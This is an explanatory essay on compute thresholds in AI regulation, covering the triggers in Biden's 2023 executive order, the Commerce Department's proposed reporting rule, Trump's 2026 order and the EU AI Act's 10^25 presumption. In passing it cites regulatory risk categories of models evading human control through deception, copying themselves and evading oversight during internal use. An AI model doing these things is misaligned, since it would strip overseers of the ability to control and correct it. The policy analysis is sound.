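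The largest biological sequence models used far less compute than the largest chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed them all. The biological trigger is a thousand times lower. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey of nearly a hundred such models, found one above that trigger and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of it. A larger model followed in June 2024.

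| Model | Estimated training compute | Position under the 10^23 trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 10^24 | Ten times above |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Six times above |
| Galactica-120B | More than 10^23 | Above, but probably outside the rule because it learned mostly from text |
| ESM2-15B, Nucleotide Transformer | 10^22 or more | Below |

The usual formula reproduces the estimate for xTrimoPGLM-100B. For 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, C = 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built the model, so the American reporting duty may never have applied to the one existing model above the threshold. The figure for ESM3 comes from its developer's side, in Amazon's press release *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3*. The release gives "1 trillion teraflops", which is 10^12 × 10^12, or 10^24 operations,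 and describes this as more than any other known biology model had used.

Unlike the general trigger, the biological one was set at the level of the largest models that already existed in its field when the order was issued. That suggests the government was more immediately concerned about biological models, or perhaps only wanted to hear about the largest models in a field it knew little about. The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23, and its drafters may not have known how close the largest models were to that threshold.

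The number looks provisional, because Biden set it before getting the results of two inquiries that the same order called for. He told the Secretary of Defense to commission a National Academies study on how AI could increase biological risks, including the risks from models trained on biological data. He also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to assess which types of model might present CBRN risks and to recommend how to regulate them. Other provisions dealt with the point at which a design becomes a real molecule, directing agencies that fund life-science research to make recipients buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders.

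The trigger also had several gaps. The word "primarily" excluded models trained mostly on non-biological data. Epoch AI calculated that a general model using 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences without having to be reported, because proteins would be a minority of its data and its total compute would be below 10^26 operations. Such a model might match or exceed the smaller biological models that did have to be reported. The trigger also covered only biological sequences, so it would presumably have excluded the drug-discovery system that Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example, which worked with chemicals and produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules.

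The order also left unclear whether universities had to report their models. The model-reporting duty applied to "companies", a word that the order does not define, whereas the cluster duty applied to companies, individuals and other organizations. A university laboratory could at least have argued that the model-reporting duty did not apply to it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogued 1,196 publicly documented biology models and found that universities produce the vast majority of them.

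Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. It works only if more compute reliably means more risk, and researchers have measured that relationship much less thoroughly for biological models than for general ones. Data quality also seems to matter more for biological models. They add that specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a great many laboratories. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times the compute of specialised protein models such as AlphaFold. A threshold set near the level of the top protein language models could easily miss the specialised ones.

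### Foreign customers

The third trigger concerned people outside the United States who rent American computing power. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules under which cloud providers would report whenever a foreign person used their machines to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The provider would have to disclose the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. It would also have to collect similar reports from foreign companies that resell its services.

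Commerce was to work out which models had such capabilities. Until then, a model counted as having them if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster of the kind described in the fourth trigger. This is the only provision in section 4.2 that equates an amount of compute with a particular danger. It does not necessarily mean the drafters thought models became capable of dangerous hacking at 10^26 operations.

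The provision may mention hacking simply because its legal basis required a connection to hacking, whatever else officials feared that foreign developers might do with a large model. Biden's letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), presents these provisions as further steps in a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. President Obama had declared that emergency in 2015, years before anyone trained a model of this size. It gave Biden broad powers over foreign transactions, but he had to use them against the threat that the emergency was about.

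The contents of the reports also suggest that the aim was visibility. The reports would identify the customer and the training run but include no results from tests of hacking ability. A companion provision called for rules to make foreign resellers verify their customers and record names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. Investigators could use such records to trace an attack to the person who rented the machines, even if that person had never trained a model.

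### Clusters

The fourth trigger was based on computing speed. It applied to any cluster of machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Link speed matters because the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if nobody had yet trained anything on it.

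The two units fit together neatly. At full speed the cluster would reach the general trigger in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

which is 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster trigger thus picked out sites that could produce a reportable general model within about a month. It would take some 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier to build one.

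Smaller clusters could produce the same model more slowly. One with a tenth of the capacity would need 116 days at full speed and about 290 days at 40 per cent of that speed. A domestic company that trained a model this way would still have to report it under the general trigger. A foreign customer's run would not meet the third trigger, which required both the 10^26 operations and the large cluster. A customer who spread the work over several data centres might also fall outside it.

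The cluster trigger was far too high to be useful for biology. The Chinese team trained xTrimoPGLM-100B on 768 A100 chips, whose combined peak is about 2.4 × 10^17 operations per second, or roughly a four-hundredth of the reportable capacity. At full speed, that cluster could reach the order's threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, in five days. The government could not have learned who was designing proteins from even a complete register of reportable clusters.

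### Why biology had its own number and hacking did not

The drafters probably set a lower threshold for biological design models because they saw them as a separate class. These models learn from a distinctive kind of data and need too little compute to reach the general trigger, but a lower threshold for all models would have covered many ordinary ones. Restricting the lower threshold to models trained mainly on biological sequences solved both problems in principle.

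Hacking ability is harder to tie to a distinct kind of model. A model that is good at writing and understanding software can also be good at finding flaws in it, and the most capable general models are the most likely to have both skills. The drafters seem to have thought so too, since elsewhere in the order they told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security to try out AI systems "such as large-language models" for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in government networks. If the main cyber risk came from large general models, the 10^26 threshold already covered them, and the third trigger needed only to add foreign customers.

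Biological weapons therefore came under two triggers. The definition's example is about helping non-experts, which a general chatbot might do by explaining the steps, and the developer of such a model would have to report it at 10^26 operations. The 10^23 trigger covered specialised tools, which are more useful to someone who already knows some biology. Loss of control came under only the general trigger, and it is hard to think of a type of data or customer that the drafters could have used to define a narrower one.

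The drafters adjusted the compute threshold to suit a particular danger only in the biological trigger. Even there, they more plausibly based 10^23 on the size of models in that field than on an estimate of the compute needed to design a pathogen. They reused 10^26 for hacking, which suggests they had no such estimate for cyber attacks either.

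## The Commerce Department's reporting rule and the 2026 order

A federal agency can normally issue regulations only where Congress has authorized them. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents make sure American industry can supply the military. The act let his officials collect information from AI companies but limited the reasons they could give for wanting it, so their stated reasons for the reports are not a straightforward guide to the purpose of the 10^26 threshold.

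### A statute for surveying industry

Section 705 of the act lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including to study whether American industry can support "the national defense". Congress has expanded that phrase over the years to include energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The president has delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which uses it through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.

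*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explains that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys, each ending in a long report on a single industry. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

BIS again began with a mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent the survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Later comments from a trade association, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), give some idea of what the survey asked. *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) mentions questions about general performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. SIIA also complained of a focus on a "pause" in development or deployment, and argued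 that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. If those complaints were about the survey, as seems likely, BIS had asked companies what would make them stop and who else had a say, which would suggest that it wanted to know more than whether the army could buy enough AI.

### What the proposed rule required

BIS proposed replacing the one-off survey with permanent reporting. It published the proposed rule in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment.

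Anyone in the United States who planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to email BIS. So would anyone planning to acquire or build a computing cluster above the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second. Notices would be due quarterly, on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop writing to BIS.

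Each notice covered the next six months and a new one came every three months, so a run planned well in advance would appear in two notices before it began. But a company that decided late could finish training at about the time its first answers were due. For example, it could announce a run of 10^26 operations on 15 April and start it the next day. On a cluster just large enough to report, that run would take about 29 days at a realistic speed.

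The questions had to cover the topics listed in Biden's order, but BIS could add others, because the proposed rule described questions that "may not be limited to" those topics.

BIS kept the 10^26 threshold but asked for comments on it. It raised the networking condition for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and counted fine-tuning as training. It also defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres, whose status the order had left unclear. BIS left models covered by the 10^23 biological threshold to a separate survey, so the main rule omitted the only compute threshold that the order had adapted to a particular danger.

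BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is surprisingly wide, since BIS had surveyed the likely companies more than seven months earlier, but it may have been protecting confidential answers. BIS also said that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

### The official reasons

The statute's influence is clearest in the explanation that BIS published with the rule. BIS first addressed supply, arguing that the government had to know how many companies were developing dual-use foundation models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to encourage more development. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and easier to manoeuvre, and makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise. BIS said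 dual-use foundation models might improve these products further. Other countries were trying to use such models in their own defences, so American contractors would need them too.

BIS was also concerned about reliability and security. An unpredictable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident, so officials needed to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they tested them. An enemy might also disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on, and the government could not judge that risk without knowing how developers protected their models.

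BIS addressed the dangers in the order's definition only in its last argument. It said that foreign adversaries or "non-state actors" might use dual-use foundation models to develop weapons and other dangerous technologies, and that the defence industry had to prepare for that. BIS therefore asked for the red-team results listed in the order, which covered biological weapons, software exploits, influencing events and self-replication. Officials could use those results to decide whether to invest in the defence industry to counteract a dangerous capability, and to judge whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

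Bioweapons and exploits fit this argument well enough. If a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen, the country may need more vaccines or better detectors, and section 705 is meant for finding out about such needs.

Self-replication fits much less well. A model that copies itself to other machines without permission is not an adversary's tool, at least not at first. The argument about reliability would have suited it better, but BIS made that argument about accidents with military equipment, not models that evade their developers. BIS also repeated the order's definition, including the example about escaping human control through deception, without explaining why the defence industry should care about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the rule, gave cyber attacks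 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as its examples of dangerous capabilities. Companies would still have to report on loss of control, but the department's case for the rule hardly depended on it.

### The real aim, or the one the statute allowed?

BIS's stated reason may be the real one, in which case the threshold existed to inform the government about an industry on which the military would depend. Alternatively, officials may have been worried about dangerous models and written about military equipment because their legal authority, the Defense Production Act, concerns defence production.

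The threshold fits the supply argument poorly. An office that wanted to know which models a missile maker could use would start with the models on the market, and BIS's threshold excluded nearly all of them. The required questions do not fit the argument well either. BIS explained that most of its industry surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances and production, but the AI rule did not require questions on any of these topics. It required questions about training plans, security and test results, which an official would ask if worried about what a model might do or who might steal it.

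The department's leaders also presented the rule mainly as a way to stay informed. Raimondo said it would help the government keep pace with new developments. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said it would help officials understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler said it would help identify capabilities as they emerged at the frontier.

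This evidence suggests that visibility was a real aim, and that much of the material about military equipment was there to satisfy the statute. The military interest may still have been genuine. Bullock thought up-to-date information about frontier models might matter more to military preparedness than the rule's critics expected.

The rule doesn't show whether officials wanted only information about large training runs. Section 705 is a power to obtain information, so an official who would have preferred to license those runs would still have had to write a reporting rule. The survey apparently included a question about pauses, which suggests some interest in what would happen after a bad test result. But officials could have asked when a company would stop without wanting to stop it themselves, and nothing in the proposed rule gave BIS the power to do so.

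### Objections and replies

The most basic objection was that the rule misused the statute's emergency powers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule on this ground, arguing that AI was not an emergency and that the reports would continue indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he said that collecting such industrial data in peacetime would intrude inappropriately on American businesses.

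Bullock replied that the critics' policy complaint was reasonable but their legal argument was weak. Nothing in section 705 limits it to one-off surveys, and presidents of both parties had used the Defense Production Act for purposes well outside military production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. He also thought that only a company covered by the rule could easily challenge it in court, and the leading developers had not objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year and more time to answer. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule for the "valuable visibility" it would provide, but urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly. Such a law would have resolved the legal complaint, and officials would not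 have had to justify every question on defence grounds.

Most of the industry's objections were about paperwork. BIS had estimated that 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 333 hours each, which is roughly eight weeks of one person's time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought this far too low, since a company would have to involve its engineers, testers, lawyers and sales forecasters, and it asked for annual reports. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. BIS had already explained that it chose quarterly notices to get timely information on a schedule companies could plan around. The Center for AI Policy agreed, and considered the cost minimal compared with the cost of training a large model. Annual reports would also have defeated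 much of the rule's purpose, because a company can train a large model in a few months.

Companies also worried about who might read their answers. SIIA objected to emailing sensitive details and asked BIS to say whether the reports would be exempt from public-records requests. The Defense Production Act already barred officials from disclosing such information unless the president decided that withholding it would harm the national defence. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing system, which would have replaced email at fairly low cost.

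In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation accepted that the government should gather data about the industry but wanted a model's performance to trigger the reports. The Center noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had just published draft guidelines that assessed models by their capabilities. It also asked how an open-source project with many informal contributors could report who "owns" its weights. Supporters of the rule treated compute as a temporary measure. The Center for AI Policy called it an interim threshold, and Encode, another advocacy group, considered it probably the best proxy currently available, to be modified or abandoned as soon as possible.

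The statute's wording also affected the comments. SIIA asked BIS to collect only records narrowly tailored to "national defense" concerns. OpenAI, according to Bullock, wanted the government to use the information only to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Under a strict reading of either request, BIS might have struggled to justify asking about a model's tendency to copy itself. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for*, a Future of Life Institute submission, used the same language to ask for more, proposing a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel through which AI workers could report information "vital to the national defense".

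### Revocation

Bullock had predicted that the reports would continue unless the next administration changed course. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148. Americans for Prosperity (2025) reported with approval that it revoked dozens of the previous administration's actions, including Executive Order 14110.

BIS appears never to have finalized its rule. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal regulations, still lists it as a proposal, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew it. BIS still had its power under the Defense Production Act, which Trump had not changed, but it was no longer under instruction to use it. The quarterly notices seem never to have begun, so the January 2024 survey is the only known collection of reports under section 4.2.

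### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told several agencies to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

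The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this section does not authorise mandatory licences or permits.

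The 2026 order sets no threshold for training operations, no minimum number of parameters and no reporting duty for clusters. Officials might privately use training compute to decide which models to test, but the order directs them to measure cyber capability.

| | Proposed reporting rule (2024) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | A training run above 10^26 operations | The result of a classified cyber test |
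| Who applies the test | The developer, by estimating its compute | The director of the NSA |
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| When the government hears | Up to six months before training | When the developer chooses, with up to 30 days' access before wider sharing |
| Dangers in the definition | CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber attacks |

The order's focus on hacking probably reflects recent events. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the order as a response to increasingly powerful models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that April. An early draft would have made the reviews mandatory, and a later one set the access period at 90 days. Officials had used compute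 in 2023 because they could not define which models were dangerous, but by 2026 they had a model whose hacking ability they could test and a specific reason to test it.

One of the main reasons for counting operations was to let a company know before training whether a legal duty applied. Making the scheme voluntary also removed that reason. Under the 2026 order, a developer that wants to know how the order applies to it can ask.

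The government gave up a lot in exchange. The NSA cannot test a model that is still only planned. The order does not require companies to disclose their training plans, their security measures or the results of testing their models for biological weapons risks. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the threshold keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. She objects that the public will not know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently, and that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Outsiders could roughly estimate which models exceeded the published 10^26 threshold, but they have no comparable way to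 check the NSA's decisions.

Officials had 60 days to build all this, and an administration official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House met the 1 August deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

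On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its terms include internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. The Accord therefore covers biological misuse and something close to loss of control, both of which the June order leaves out. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

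## The EU AI Act: 10^25 operations as a presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's compute threshold has lasted longer than the American one. Negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his executive order, and the figure was still in the AI Act in July 2026, well after Trump had revoked that order. European lawmakers used 10^25 in place of a comparison between a model and the best models of its time, whereas Biden's officials used 10^26 in place of a definition based on dangerous tasks.

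### From operations to systemic risk

Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Any model with high-impact capabilities is legally a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", and its provider (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the European market) has extra duties.

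No step in this chain requires anyone to identify a hazard. If the best models were all hopeless at biology, hacking and deception, they would still have high-impact capabilities, because no other model was better. Now suppose that every model, including those several years old, could help someone make a poison. The old models would not have high-impact capabilities, since newer ones had overtaken them, but a poisoner could still use them as easily as before. The European Commission accepts something like this in its Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, where it says it expects the group of systemic-risk models to change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to more capable systems.

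Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model.

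*Recital 111* connects the two definitions by stating that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities and that training compute is one of the relevant approximations for capability. The lawmakers therefore assumed the link between capability and danger instead of asking regulators to demonstrate it for each model.

Article 51 lets regulators use benchmarks and other technical tools, as well as compute, to identify high-impact capabilities. An external study for the Commission's research service, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes using principal components analysis to condense models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks into a few general capability scores. Regulators could then see which models were close to the best. This would replace compute with a more direct measure of capability, but it would still only rank models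 against one another.

### Notice before the training run ends

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it learns that the model will. The earlier example model, which needs 9 × 10^25 operations, would cross the European threshold about a ninth of the way through its training run. Its developer could work this out from its plans, so it would have to notify the Commission before the model crossed the threshold.

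Recital 112 says early notice is feasible because companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power in advance. Such notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate which ones are about to reach the market. This is especially important, according to the recital, for models that developers plan to publish openly, because safeguards are harder to apply after release.

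This part of the Act has a similar purpose to Biden's reporting duty, but it doesn't let the Commission monitor AI research in general. The Act mostly exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission interprets the notification duty as one of a few that apply during that period.

The provider can also dispute the classification by arguing that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. Because the provider has to make the case, the Commission can impose the extra duties without first proving that a large model is dangerous.

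Particular hazards become relevant again when a company tries to rebut the presumption. The company might show that its model is large but weak, or that some feature of it rules out large-scale harm. The Act's very broad definition of systemic risk makes rebuttal harder, because showing that a model cannot help with weapons would not address concerns about public health or fundamental rights.

### Models below the threshold

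The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. The Commission can judge compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. It can also consider what kinds of input and output the model handles, how many businesses and people use it, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can access.

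A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation, but must wait six months and give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as having systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

Designation partly addresses the complaint that a compute threshold misses small but dangerous models. If a developer found a better training method and needed only 5 × 10^24 operations to train a general-purpose model that performs as well as the best models, regulators could classify it from its test results or designate it. They could not do this for a specialised protein-design model, because this part of the Act covers only general-purpose models. The Act has no equivalent of the biological trigger in Biden's order. Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with part of the risk from models trained with little compute.

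### What the extra duties involve

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. It must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack.

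These duties are heavier than the reporting duties in Biden's order, but less specific about the danger. The order had an interim list of subjects for tests, whereas a European provider has to test for "systemic risks", so the content of its tests depends on what that phrase covers. (A later code of practice narrowed it.)

The duties address several risks. Securing the model and its hardware protects mainly against theft, and incident reports could concern anything from a chemical attack to a faulty update. The rule on internal use is more useful against loss of control. The Commission explains that some models a company uses only for internal processes do not count as being on the market, but that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore still apply to a model that evaded oversight while its developer was using it only internally.

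The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. In the first year, providers notified the AI Office of their models and discussed compliance with its staff. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it will continue those discussions and use its powers where discussion is not enough. It can demand information, test a model, require safeguards, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Neither the Act nor the US executive order requires a licence to train a model, but under the Act a bad test result can have legal consequences that it did not have under the order.

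### The risks in recital 110

*Recital 110* has the fullest list of the risks lawmakers feared. It is long and states several of them twice in different words. The table sorts the risks and compares them with the definition in Biden's order.

| Kind of risk | What recital 110 lists | In the American definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes |
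| Loss of control | Unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent; models that copy themselves or train other models | Evasion of human control, yes; self-replication only in the interim list of tests |
| Accidents and breakdowns | Major accidents; disruption of critical sectors; chain reactions that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity | Not as examples |
| Bias | Discriminatory content; harm to individuals, communities or societies | No |
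| Disinformation and democracy | False or illegal content; damage to democratic processes, privacy and human rights | No |

Some entries belong in more than one row. A saboteur might use a model that can control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, or the model might act against its owner's wishes. The recital's list is also explicitly incomplete.

Its longest passage describes the weapons, cyber and control risks as ones that "international approaches have so far identified". The phrase probably refers to texts such as the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which appeared the same autumn. If so, the negotiators adopted a list that other governments had already agreed on, rather than drawing up their own and then looking for an amount of compute to match it.

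The Act's definition therefore overlaps heavily with the American one, but it is much broader. It includes discrimination and fake content among the risks of the largest models, which Biden's order had handled separately from its compute thresholds.

A systemic risk is supposed to be specific to high-impact capabilities, but a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations can write a false news story or treat job applicants unfairly. More capable models may do such harm more persuasively or on a larger scale, but the damage probably depends more on how many people use a model than on how much compute went into it. The recital allows for this by saying that systemic risks increase with both capability and reach. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, also listed the fit between systemic risks and highly capable models among the challenges of the December deal.

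The European Commission has changed its examples of systemic risk. The December 2024 version of its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* listed easier development of chemical or biological weapons, problems of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. A few months later, the Commission had dropped discrimination and disinformation from that sentence, though it still cited recital 110. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, sent in March 2025 to the EU commissioner responsible for technology, took the broader view and quoted the recital's words on discrimination, disinformation and democratic values. The recital supports the letter's view, since it plainly includes both discrimination and disinformation.

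### How a law about uses came to cover models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their use, not the size of their models. It banned a few uses, put strict rules on "high-risk" ones, such as those affecting people's safety or rights, and left most others alone. It barely regulated the models themselves. Kutterer explains that a company supplying a model to other businesses only had to cooperate with them.

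General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because nobody could say in advance what they were for. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched. That position extended some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, but a provider could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and wanted duties for foundation models of any size.

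The two sides then had to agree on a single text in "trilogues", closed negotiations that include the Commission. At the meeting of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission proposed a two-tier compromise, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Basic practices such as documentation and testing would apply to all foundation models, and further duties such as outside audits would apply to some.

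Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and drafted its compromises. On 17 October it circulated a paper with its own tiers, as Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement signed with three AI start-ups, describes the plan as having three levels, with transparency rules for all foundation models and additional rules for "very capable" ones. The presidency proposed to identify the very capable models by their training compute. It also wanted a tier for general-purpose systems "at scale", so it treated capability and number of users separately from the beginning.

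In a paper it gave to negotiators that month, Google (2023) objected to using either operations or user numbers to measure risk. It wanted the law to state the aim of addressing new risks from new capabilities and to leave the choice of tests to voluntary codes. Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it had identified a real gap in the plan. The presidency's criteria could identify large or popular models but could not measure what those models could do.

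After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers looked close. Parliament had dropped its demand for rules on every foundation model, and the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading companies, most of them not European, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* reports that Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for deciding which models were "high-impact". Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes a Spanish plan of 7 November to give the Commission sole power to enforce certain foundation-model duties.

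### France, Germany and Italy object

The deal then broke down. By mid-November several governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Italy joined them in a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", initially without penalties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they objected to "untested norms". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributes the change of position to pressure from AI companies in those countries.

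The argument for regulating uses had some force, since the Act had taken that approach from the start. But Senator Hirono's objection, that a general-purpose tool has too many uses for such rules, applied here too. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, added that the whole burden would fall on the companies building applications, even though model providers often have more bargaining power in contract negotiations with them.

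On 19 November the Commission circulated another compromise, which combined tiers with codes of practice. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach at the end of the month, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The final trilogue began on 6 December and ended in a political agreement on the 8th. The agreement let providers show compliance by following a code of practice, which the three governments had wanted, but it kept binding duties for the largest models, with an office to enforce them.

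### How 10^26 became 10^25

The most useful evidence about the compute threshold is a draft that the Spanish presidency sent to national ambassadors on 28 November 2023. That draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's order. By 7 December it was 10^25, according to a leaked compromise text on which Kutterer based her account.

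| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| Reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU are enough for classification | One factor when the Commission designates a model |
| Harms in the definition of systemic risk | Serious damage to products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | Effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society |
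| Standardised model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |

The reason for the change of number is unclear, but the rest of the draft suggests one. The draft already defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4 was one of those models, but its estimated training compute of 2 × 10^25 operations was well below the draft threshold, so it would not have been presumed to have high-impact capabilities. That estimate is twice the final threshold of 10^25, so the lower number fits the definition much better.

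The negotiators may also have made the changes in the table as a package. In November, the rule on business users could have brought in GPT-4 if enough European companies were registered to use it. Once reach became only a factor for the Commission to weigh, compute was the only automatic trigger left. The December text also reserved standardised evaluation for models with systemic risk, so with a threshold above every known model, none would automatically have had to undergo it. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 solved both problems. This is a guess, but it would explain why the Europeans dropped the American figure just after adopting it.

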